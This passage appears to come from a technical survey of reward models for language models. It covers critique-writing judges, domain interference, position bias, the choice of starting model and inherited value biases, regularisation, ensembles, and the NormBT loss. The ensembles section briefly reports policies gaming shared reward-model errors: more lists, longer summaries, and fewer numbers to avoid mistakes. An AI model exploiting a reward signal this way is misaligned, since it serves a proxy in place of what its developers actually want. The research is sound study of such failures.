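In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to written critiques. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 40,500 human-annotated pairs to explain a given preference. This model then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs, and they trained a smaller judge on these explained pairs. In each of three further rounds, the judge labelled 500,000 new pairs, the larger model explained the labels, and the judge trained on the result.

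To avoid generic explanations, they sampled several for each pair and scored each one by its log-probability with the pair as context, divided by its log-probability without the pair, with the sign reversed. An explanation with log-probabilities of −50 with the pair and −100 without it scores −0.5. A stock phrase with log-probabilities of −50 and −55 scores −0.91, so it ranks below the first.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for three types of reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench contains pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

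| Test | Linear head | Pairwise label | Written critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 70.2 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 78.3 | 81.1 | 89.8 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 88.2 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 67.1 | 69.4 | 83.7 |

Critiques made a large difference in mathematics and reasoning but hardly any in chat and knowledge. A model can check a calculation by redoing it, but writing more text doesn't supply a missing fact. The comparison isn't fully matched, because only the judge that wrote critiques learned from the unlabelled pairs and the larger model's explanations. The knowledge scores also look too high. Other scalar models with 8 to 70 billion parameters score about 60% on knowledge, so the training data may overlap with the test.

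GRAM-R² relies on explanations written after the fact, which transferred badly in the 2024 study. It differs from that study in the amount of data, the selection of explanations and a final round of training on human-written explanations. No experiment has isolated which of these accounts for the different result.

### Whether the starting model must already reason

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning judge on HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 human preference pairs. Training failed when they started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but worked with a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. They concluded that the method requires such a model.

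Other results suggest a weaker conclusion, that ordinary instruction-tuned models can improve but reasoning models start higher and stay ahead. GRAM-R² and the judges from 2024 started from ordinary models, but they learned from examples of critiques. Su and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with separate training for each domain. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench's safety, mathematics and code pairs rose from 65.1% to 72.6%, while that of a reasoning model of similar size rose from 72.5% to 81.3%.

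The HelpSteer3 results also show where a linear head remains competitive. Both models in this table were trained on the multilingual part of the dataset. The scalar model started from the 70-billion-parameter model, and the other started from the reasoning model. The last row covers pairs in which the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted.

| RM-Bench pairs | Linear head | Written critique |
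|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| Code | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Safety | 94.1 | 92.9 |
| Misleading style | 80.0 | 75.1 |

The scalar model scored nine points higher on chat and five points higher on misleading style, so a written critique does not guarantee that length or formatting won't sway the judgement.

### Interference between domains

A general-purpose judge has to assess mathematics, code and safety, and training on one can make it worse at another. Su and colleagues describe this with gradients. If g_d is the gradient of the loss in domain d and λ_d is that domain's weight, one training step changes the loss in domain e by about

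−η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ_{d≠e} λ_d ⟨g_e, g_d⟩].

If two domains each have a weight of 0.5 and their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), the step lowers the second domain's loss by 1.5η but raises the first's by 0.5η.

A 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 86.6% to 96.4% but lowered its safety accuracy from 71.9% to 68.9%. When the training mix also included code and safety, safety accuracy rose to 82.2% and mathematics accuracy fell to 92.6%.

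The RM-OPD method trains a separate teacher for each domain and combines them in one student. The student writes a critique, and the teacher for that domain computes how likely it would be to write each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole critique, so it can reward bad reasoning that leads to a correct verdict.

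The method also gives the domains equal weight. Mathematical critiques are long and would otherwise supply 63% of the training tokens. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. The full student averaged 79.5% on twelve test sets from the three domains, compared with 79.1% for the specialist teachers.

Skill at judging mathematics, code and safety evidently carries over only in part to tasks without a checkable answer. On ordinary chat pairs, the student scored 61.0%, the untrained model 59.4% and a judge trained on the mixed data 58.1%. In creative writing, the student scored 5.3 points higher than the mixed-data judge on a best-of-n test but lower on a pairwise test (65.0% against 67.7%).

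### Answer order, prompt wording and empty openings

The order of the responses can change a pairwise judge's verdict. Suppose the better response's raw score is 0.5 higher, and whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 1.0. The judge picks the better response with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82 when it comes first, but only σ(−0.5) = 0.38 when it comes second, which makes the verdict wrong. GRAM averages the probabilities from both orders, which gives 0.60 here and the correct ranking. This doubles the computation, and it works reliably only if the bonus is the same in both orders.

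The wording of the judge's instructions can affect its judgements because the instructions are part of its input. If new wording shifts the hidden representations of all responses by the same vector, a Yes-token model's log-odds change equally for every response and the ranking stays the same. A pairwise label depends on a single representation of both responses, so the same shift favours either the first or the second response. Wording that affects some responses more than others can change the ranking in either design.

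Before any preference training, the Llama judge of Mahan and colleagues ranked 52.3% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 67.8% when it asked for an explanation first. The difference is not due to wording alone, because writing an explanation also gives the model more computation. Even so, an accuracy figure for a text judge applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

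A judge's written reasons can also support a superficial preference. In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list and praised its detail, although the user had asked for only two species. After training with DPO, the judge chose the shorter response because it followed the request.

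A judge may also overrate an empty opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step with no solution after it. Swapping the order of the responses doesn't help, because the opening is there in both orders. Builders can test for this by having the judge compare correct answers with such openings. They should also repeat part of the test with the responses swapped and the instructions reworded, and count how many verdicts change.

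### When to use a written judgement

Written judgements transfer better when the model can work out the verdict, for example by checking a calculation or tracing a program, and when the starting model already reasons well. They suit evaluations and data labelling, where the number of judgements is limited. A judge can keep improving in distribution while its transfer gets worse, so it helps to measure accuracy on a new domain after each round of training.

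A linear head is better for most reinforcement learning, and for chat when the training pairs resemble the responses it will score. Scoring that takes 10 GPU-hours with a linear head would take more than 1,000 with written critiques and more than 32,000 with 32 votes.

For a new domain with a limited budget, a pairwise judge without critiques is worth trying, especially if the builder has unlabelled responses for pretraining. Another option is to label pairs from the new domain with a reasoning judge and train a linear head on them. The head would take little compute to run but would also learn the judge's systematic errors, so the test pairs need human labels.

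## Choosing the starting language model

A reward model's linear head has a few thousand weights, while the network beneath it has billions, and pretraining sets nearly all of those before preference training begins. The choice of starting model therefore affects the reward model's accuracy on new tasks. It also introduces preferences that are absent from the training pairs.

Training on a preference pair raises the reward of unseen responses whose hidden representations are similar to that of the chosen response. The starting model largely determines which responses have similar representations. Fine-tuning can change these similarities, but preference labels carry little information. Each label carries at most one bit, so 100,000 labels carry at most 12.5 kilobytes.

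Suppose the training pairs train the reward head to reward a direction in the hidden representation that stands for a good answer, and no pair has "love" or "freedom" as an answer. In one starting model, "love" lies at 0.9 along that direction and "freedom" at 0.7. In another, the values are swapped. The two reward models can fit every training pair equally well and still rank the two words in opposite order.

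### Effects on accuracy

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 models on the RewardBench leaderboard had started from a Llama-3 model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this common choice in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using one small preference dataset and tuning the learning rate separately for each model. Replacing Llama with the best starting model of similar size raised the RewardBench score by a relative 3% to 14%. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families were the most reliable alternatives.

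The starting model's stage of training also matters. The next table shows RewardBench accuracy (%) for reward models all derived from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Tulu 3 is a chat model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The overall score also includes ordinary chat pairs, on which every model scored 93% to 95%.

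| Starting model | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points, and the two later stages together lowered the score by 4.0. The reasoning score fell the most, which is odd because the last stage trains mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that alignment training slightly degrades other abilities, and they note that most of RewardBench's reasoning pairs test code. The comparison of successive stages covers only one model family, so the drop may not occur in others.

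*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also found that a reward model inherits abilities from its starting model's later training. The benchmark is a harder successor to RewardBench, and most of its categories require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better on the mathematics problems than models ten times larger built on Llama and Tulu. In other categories the preference data mattered more. One dataset helped with safety and another with factual accuracy.

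The two studies had different results for Llama. It did well overall in Malik and colleagues' experiments, which used different training data and test questions. The ranking of starting models evidently depends on the data and the task, so a builder can't simply take it from a leaderboard.

Existing benchmark scores help to narrow the choice. Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward model accuracy across the 40 models that Ahrabian and colleagues tested, but they were poor at identifying the best few. A regression on the number of parameters and four benchmarks (two for code, one for safety and one for following instructions) was better at identifying the top five to ten. However, the researchers fitted and evaluated the final regression on the same 40 models, so it would probably do less well on new ones. Their whole search took about 4,500 GPU-hours, or roughly 110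 per starting model, so many teams could compare three or four candidates themselves.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Two reward models with similar accuracy can still favour different values. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced exhaustive token search to look for such differences. They paired a prompt that asks for a one-word answer with every token in the model's vocabulary and ranked the pairs by reward. This takes about 128,000 evaluations for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma model. Because the search scores every token rather than a sample, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

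Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest rewards to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also high. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest rewards to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low rewards to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this happens because such words appear disproportionately in rejected responses.

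The ten reward models' rankings were more alike when two models shared a starting model, which on its own accounted for about 27% of the variation in similarity. But models close together on the RewardBench leaderboard also had similar rankings, and once the regression included leaderboard position, the starting model added little (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position). Ten models are too few to separate the two effects well. The three highest-placed models were all built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so they shared a starting model and a size as well as a high position.

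The reward models also inherited a preference for common words. Even after the researchers controlled for how positive a word is, five of the ten models gave more frequent words higher rewards for the "greatest thing" prompt, and eight did so for a "worst thing" prompt. Language models learn word frequency in pretraining, and it has no obvious bearing on whether a word is a good answer.

They also compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million votes from a website where volunteers choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. On average, a reward model agreed with the volunteers on the order of two items about 65% of the time, and with another reward model about 78% of the time. The volunteers aren't a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the reward models differed from the volunteers in some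 of the same ways. For example, they ranked "universe" and "technology" much lower than the volunteers did.

### Agency and communion

The same group's 2026 follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measures the difference between "love" and "freedom" more systematically. It uses psychology's distinction between agency (individual goals) and communion (relationships). A dictionary compiled by psychologists lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "family" and "friends" for communion.

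The researchers again used ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They wrote 54 prompts by combining different adjectives, phrases such as "of all time", and ways of asking for a single word. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. For each model and prompt, they recorded the median rank of the words in each category.

When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. This is evidence against a simple bias towards the sound or frequency of certain words, which would raise their rank under both prompts. Results from a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher than Llama-based models did for the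 best thing and lower for the worst thing. However, the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words had the same direction under both prompts, so they may reflect how often the words appeared in training more than how the models evaluate them.

The effect size, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was between 0.40 and 0.43. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap considerably. The difference is easier to see among the highest rewards, which influence a policy most. On average, five of a Gemma-based model's top ten tokens were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. Communion words still outnumber agency words at the top of the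 Llama-based models' lists, so these models favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited this difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. The researchers computed the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency words higher, while Gemma ranked the communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so instruction tuning can't be its only source.

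They then looked for the words on which the two language models differ most, without choosing categories in advance. The log of the ratio of two models' probabilities is itself an implicit reward. The raw ratio is misleading for rare tokens, though. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the log-ratio by the average probability:

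score = ½ (p + q) (ln q − ln p),

where p and q are the probabilities under Gemma and Llama. The meaningless token now scores about 0.000000003, whereas a word with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.31.

To check the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and those ten words received the highest scores. When they compared the original Gemma with Llama, "Freedom" scored highest among the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to widen with model size.

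This is good evidence that the difference exists before preference training starts. It doesn't show what in pretraining caused the difference, because the models' developers have not published their pretraining data.

### Whether preference training removes the difference

The ten open models differ in their data and training methods as well as their starting models. To isolate the effect of the starting model, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They trained one model from each on the 77,000 pairs in the Skywork dataset, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a separate dataset, Unified-Feedback.

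The Gemma-based model came to give higher rewards to agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model to communion words such as "families". The gap between the two models' rankings of these words was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, after which the rankings settled and the gap remained. The choice between the two datasets made little difference to the gap, but the amount of data did, and mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

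That figure does not apply to every starting model. Reward models built on a third model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. Their preference did not weaken during training on the Skywork data and may have grown. After training on 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, they still differed from the reward models built on the other two starting models.

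This persistence could come partly from the researchers' use of low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Training every weight, or using a higher learning rate, might move a reward model further from where it started. The content of the preference pairs should matter too. Ordinary pairs seldom contrast independence with companionship, so most provide no training signal to change the model's ranking of "freedom" and "love". A few thousand pairs written to include that contrast might change the ranking more than another 100,000 general ones, though nobody has tested this on these models.

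### From one word to a full response

One-word tests probably show the preferences inherited from the starting language model at their strongest. People rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever in one word, and reward models train mostly on much longer responses, so a one-word answer is unusual input. It also gives the reward head little to score except the word's associations. Responses of 300 words also differ in accuracy, clarity and relevance, which preference training covers.

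Christian and colleagues also searched for longer responses with high or low rewards. They couldn't try every sequence, so they started with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens, using the gradient to find swaps that raised or lowered the reward. The highest-scoring short answers were again variations on "love" and "life", and a longer one praised "authentic Love". The 2026 study cites these searches as preliminary evidence that the results extend beyond single words. But Christian and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Gemma-based model, so the searches can't show whether Gemma- and Llama-based models differ on longer text. Many of the strings were also ungrammatical and full of emojis, unlike anything a policy would normally write.

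A more direct test would use questions with several good answers, such as whether to take a job in another city. For each question, a builder could write two answers of equal length and quality, one stressing ambition and the other family ties, and measure the reward margin between them under reward models built from different starting models. If these margins are tiny compared with those between good and bad answers, the inherited preference will rarely decide a best-of-n choice. It could still matter in reinforcement learning, where the effect of a small margin that always favours the same kind of answer can add up over many updates.

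### Preserving the hidden representations

The starting model also contributes useful knowledge, which fine-tuning can damage. A new linear head starts with random weights u. The gradient on a chosen response's hidden representation points along u, so the first training steps push the representations of chosen responses in a random direction and those of rejected responses in the opposite direction. The network can fit the training pairs through this shift while losing distinctions that would have helped on other text.

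Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, limit the damage by keeping the original language head next to the new reward head. Both heads use the same hidden representations, and training minimises

(1 − α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss.

In the version that worked best, the text-generation loss is −ln σ(β ln π(y⁺ | x)), where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the language head gives the chosen response. With this loss, the representations have to remain useful for writing good responses as well as for scoring them. The derivative of the loss with respect to ln π(y⁺ | x) always lies between −β and −β/2, so with the default settings of α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it acts much like ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a weight of 0.0005 to 0.001. That fits a separate test in which the ordinary loss with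 a weight of 0.001 did about as well.

These terms come from considering a reward model trained against a policy optimised to exploit it. The derivation ties the policy to the reward by a formula, but the practical method uses a separate head for each, so the theory motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

The reward models were trained from Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on two other datasets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench has human judgements of chatbot answers. In the frozen models, only a small network on top of fixed representations was trained. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

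| Training pairs | Method | In distribution | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
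| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning was more accurate than the frozen model in distribution, equally accurate on MT-Bench, and less accurate on HHH-Alignment. The drop on HHH-Alignment would be expected if fine-tuning damages the representations. With more data, fine-tuning beat the frozen model on every evaluation. The regularised model beat ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison, with its largest lead, 6 to 8 points, on HHH-Alignment.

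With 400,000 pairs, training the model to generate unrelated pretraining text worked almost as well as training it to generate the chosen responses, and scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from preserving the model's representations. With 40,000 pairs, training on unrelated text scored only 74.5%, so part of the benefit must come from the chosen responses.

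With Mistral-7B as the starting model and 40,000 training pairs, regularisation raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 78.3%. More than half of that gain came from the benchmark's reasoning pairs, where accuracy ranged from 43.6% to 82.5% across the methods tested. Real differences in reasoning ability could not plausibly explain so wide a range, so formatting or another surface feature may be involved. The policies trained with these reward models are better evidence that regularisation helps. Yang and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and GPT-4o preferred the policy from the regularised reward model on 68 of 100 prompts with Gemma and 73 with Mistral.

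Regularisation that preserves the starting model's representations might also preserve its values. The 2026 study measured the agency and communion rankings of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models released by Yang and colleagues. These models were trained with regularisation on more than 630,000 preference pairs, then without it on the Skywork data. The gap between the Gemma- and Llama-based models was still striking, although about 100,000 pairs had been enough to reduce it in the study's own runs without regularisation.

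The researchers call the link conceivable and say it needs more targeted experiments. The released models also differ from the study's own in their data and their two-stage training, so regularisation may not be the cause. A fair test would train Gemma- and Llama-based models on the same pairs, with α at zero and at 0.01, and compare the gaps. Until someone runs this test, developers who add the text-generation loss to improve accuracy should check separately for inherited preferences.

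### Random seeds and ensembles

Reward models built on the same architecture can learn different preferences if their starting models were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5-based reward models that had similar accuracy in distribution but disagreed more about new responses when they came from different pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning seed differed. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated as the policy moved away from its starting point, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak.

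An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that their errors differ. The simplest method is to take the mean, while more cautious methods take the median or the minimum, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean to penalise disagreement. The cautious methods can fail if the members use different baselines, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows. If one member gives two responses 101 and 100 and another gives them 1 and 3, the minimum comes from the second member both times, so the first has no effect. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, which pushes each pair's rewards to be centred on zero.

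Ensembles of five reward models were used to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared each pick with a summary from the original policy.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it could share the ensemble's errors. A separate language model that was not trained on this data also favoured the pretraining ensemble for summaries. For chat responses, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, but both beat single models.

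Ensembles can't correct errors that all their members share. After reinforcement learning with a pretraining ensemble, about half of the chat policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors. The ensemble members mostly scored these changes as improvements, because they had all learned from the same preference pairs and extrapolated in the same direction on responses very different from those pairs.

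Weight averaging is an alternative that averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so each response needs one evaluation rather than the five that an ensemble of five would need. However, the reward models have to start from the same pretrained network. Separate pretraining runs arrange their internal features differently, so the same position in two networks can represent unrelated features, and averaging them would destroy both. Weight averaging can therefore smooth out differences between fine-tuning runs but not the larger differences between pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues point out the same limit in the early work on weight averaging and on ensembles designed to use less compute, all of which varied only the fine-tuning.

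Later studies have found differences that changing the seed would not reveal. The preference for agency or communion recurs across versions and sizes of a model family, so five Gemma-based reward models would probably share it. An ensemble of Gemma- and Llama-based models could partly cancel it, but its members would still share any errors from their preference data. The regularised model in the earlier table needed less training than an ensemble of three and did better in five of the six comparisons, though the ensemble's members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

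### Matching the reward model to the policy

For reinforcement learning, the best starting model also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, the supervised checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts raised its average to about 60, similar to what DPO achieved on the same preference data. These reward models performed similarly in training even though their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

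Reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse as training signals, despite being among the most accurate. Changing the penalty for drifting from the initial policy didn't close the gap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained model, so a shared pretraining run was not enough to prevent the drop. The experiment included only reward models that used the policy's tokeniser, so it didn't test any based on Gemma or Qwen. Performance also dropped, but by less, when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

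Best-of-n selection did not show this problem, and more accurate reward models generally picked better responses. For best-of-n alone, a builder can choose whichever starting model scores best on the target task, such as a Qwen model for mathematics. For reinforcement learning, it is safer to train a new reward model from the policy's own supervised checkpoint, using the data and settings of a successful reward model. That checkpoint also produced the most accurate reward model in the comparison of Tulu 3 stages.

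## Choosing the training loss

The training loss determines how much a reward model learns from each preference pair. The usual choice, the Bradley-Terry loss, makes larger updates when the two responses in a pair have very different hidden representations than when they are nearly identical, even if the model ranks both pairs equally badly. Several alternatives correct this imbalance or add other information. Most change overall accuracy by only a point or two, though some have larger effects on particular kinds of response.

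### What determines the size of an update

A training step should be large when the model ranks a pair badly and small when it ranks the pair well. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the step also depends on how far apart the two responses' representations are. Let Δh = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻), and let g again be the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the linear head is −gΔh, so its length is exactly

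g × ‖Δh‖,

the prediction error times the distance between the representations.

For the network below the head, the relation is only an upper bound. Let J⁺ and J⁻ be the matrices that describe how the two representations change when the network's parameters change. The gradient for those parameters is −g(J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀu, where u is the head. Now assume that ‖J⁺ − J⁻‖ ≤ L‖Δh‖ for some constant L, meaning that responses with similar representations also react similarly to a change in the parameters. The length of the whole gradient is then at most

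g × √(1 + L²‖u‖²) × ‖Δh‖.

An upper bound can't rule out a small gradient for a distant pair, so the argument also needs measurements. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between ‖Δh‖ and the full gradient of the reward margin. It was 0.93 for Gemma-2B. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

Suppose the model is undecided about two pairs, so g = 0.5 for both, and their distances are 0.2 and 2.0. The head gradients then have lengths 0.1 and 1.0, so the second pair moves the head ten times as far, although the model is equally wrong about both.

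Close pairs are often important. In one RewardBench example, the task is to write a Go function that finds a number's largest prime factor. The correct version tests whether the candidate factor j is prime, while the incorrect version tests the original number n. They differ by one letter, so a network can easily give them almost the same representation. Across RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Safety pairs, where one response may refuse a request that the other fulfils, were much further apart.

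### Rescaling each pair by its distance

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by

μ / ‖Δh‖,

where μ is a running mean of the distances in recent batches. The head gradient then has length gμ, which no longer depends on the pair's own distance. In the example, with μ = 1.1, the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, and both gradients have length 0.55.

The running mean keeps the average weight near 1 while the distances change during training. Without it, the RewardBench score of a Gemma-2B reward model fell from 73.6% to 67.8%. NormBT also gave better results than measuring distance by cosine similarity or from representations averaged over all tokens. This fits the derivation, because only the distance between the final representations appears in the head's gradient.

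Rescaling can change what the head learns first. In the earlier example with quality and length as coordinates, the training pairs had differences of (1, 0) and (2, 2). The first Bradley-Terry step misranked a new pair with difference (1, −2). NormBT scales both training differences to the same norm, so the step points along (1, 0) + (0.71, 0.71) = (1.71, 0.71). The margin on the new pair is then 1.71 − 1.42 = 0.29, and the ranking is correct.

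With fixed representations and separable data, weighting each preference pair's loss doesn't change the solution gradient descent eventually approaches. Once the model ranks a pair well, multiplying its loss by w has the same effect as subtracting ln w from its margin, and that constant becomes negligible as the margins grow. The weights matter in practice because training stops long before this limit, as when Xie and colleagues trained for one epoch.

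They also used plain gradient descent with momentum. Adam's rescaling evens out differences between batches but not the relative influence of the pairs within a batch, so NormBT should still have an effect under Adam, though possibly of a different size.

### Results with NormBT

The experiments used two starting models and 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent. The overall score is the mean of four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

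| Starting model | Training data | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, Bradley-Terry | Overall, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

NormBT raised reasoning accuracy by 5.3 points on average. Accuracy in the other categories changed by about 2.5 points at most, rising in some and falling in others. The additional pairs that NormBT ranked correctly were mainly ones with close representations, as the theory predicts.

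However, reasoning scores vary a lot between training runs. In a separate experiment with 40,000 pairs and five random seeds per loss, NormBT's average gain on reasoning was 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the gain measured by comparing two single runs would vary by almost 5 points. No one row of the table is good evidence of a gain, but the gain appears in all four settings and in the experiment with repeated seeds.

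Gains on other benchmarks were uneven. On RewardBench 2, where guessing scores about 25% in most categories, the average rose from 30.1% to 34.2%. On RM-Bench, accuracy in mathematics rose from 54.0% to 55.8%, while accuracy in code stayed at chance (50%). The ability to spot a one-letter bug in RewardBench's reasoning pairs, most of which test code, did not carry over to RM-Bench's code pairs.

Xie and colleagues also tested best-of-n selection with up to 402 responses per prompt. They scored each selected response with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement. Reward models trained with NormBT selected better responses than those trained with Bradley-Terry or its common variants. The gold model and the tested models were trained on the same dataset, so this is evidence about performance on familiar data.

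### When close pairs have unreliable labels

Two responses can have similar representations because one contains a subtle error or because they hardly differ. In the second case, the label may be nearly random. The Bradley-Terry loss gives both kinds of pair little influence on training, and NormBT gives both more.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs have a distance of 2.0, and the other 100 are near-duplicates with a distance of 0.2 and random labels. If the prediction error is 0.5 everywhere, the near-duplicates supply 1.1% of the total gradient length under Bradley-Terry and 10% under NormBT. The gradients from random labels partly cancel when the near-duplicates differ in similar ways, but a large network can also memorise each label individually.

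Some of these pairs may have unreliable labels. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in true quality. In one of their calculations, annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly, and 77.8% if the variance in quality among responses is four times as large. But responses with similar representations can differ greatly in quality. The two Go programs have almost the same text but very different quality, and running them would show which is correct.

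NormBT therefore suits pairs with checkable answers better than pairs that differ in small matters of taste. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that NormBT could amplify noise. Their datasets had mostly human or carefully curated labels, and they removed pairs with identical ratings, so the experiments don't show how it performs on noisy data. A builder can remove near-duplicates first, or cap their weight below that of an ordinary pair. Training with both losses after deliberately flipping some labels on close pairs would show how much noise NormBT can tolerate.

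### Keeping rewards centred

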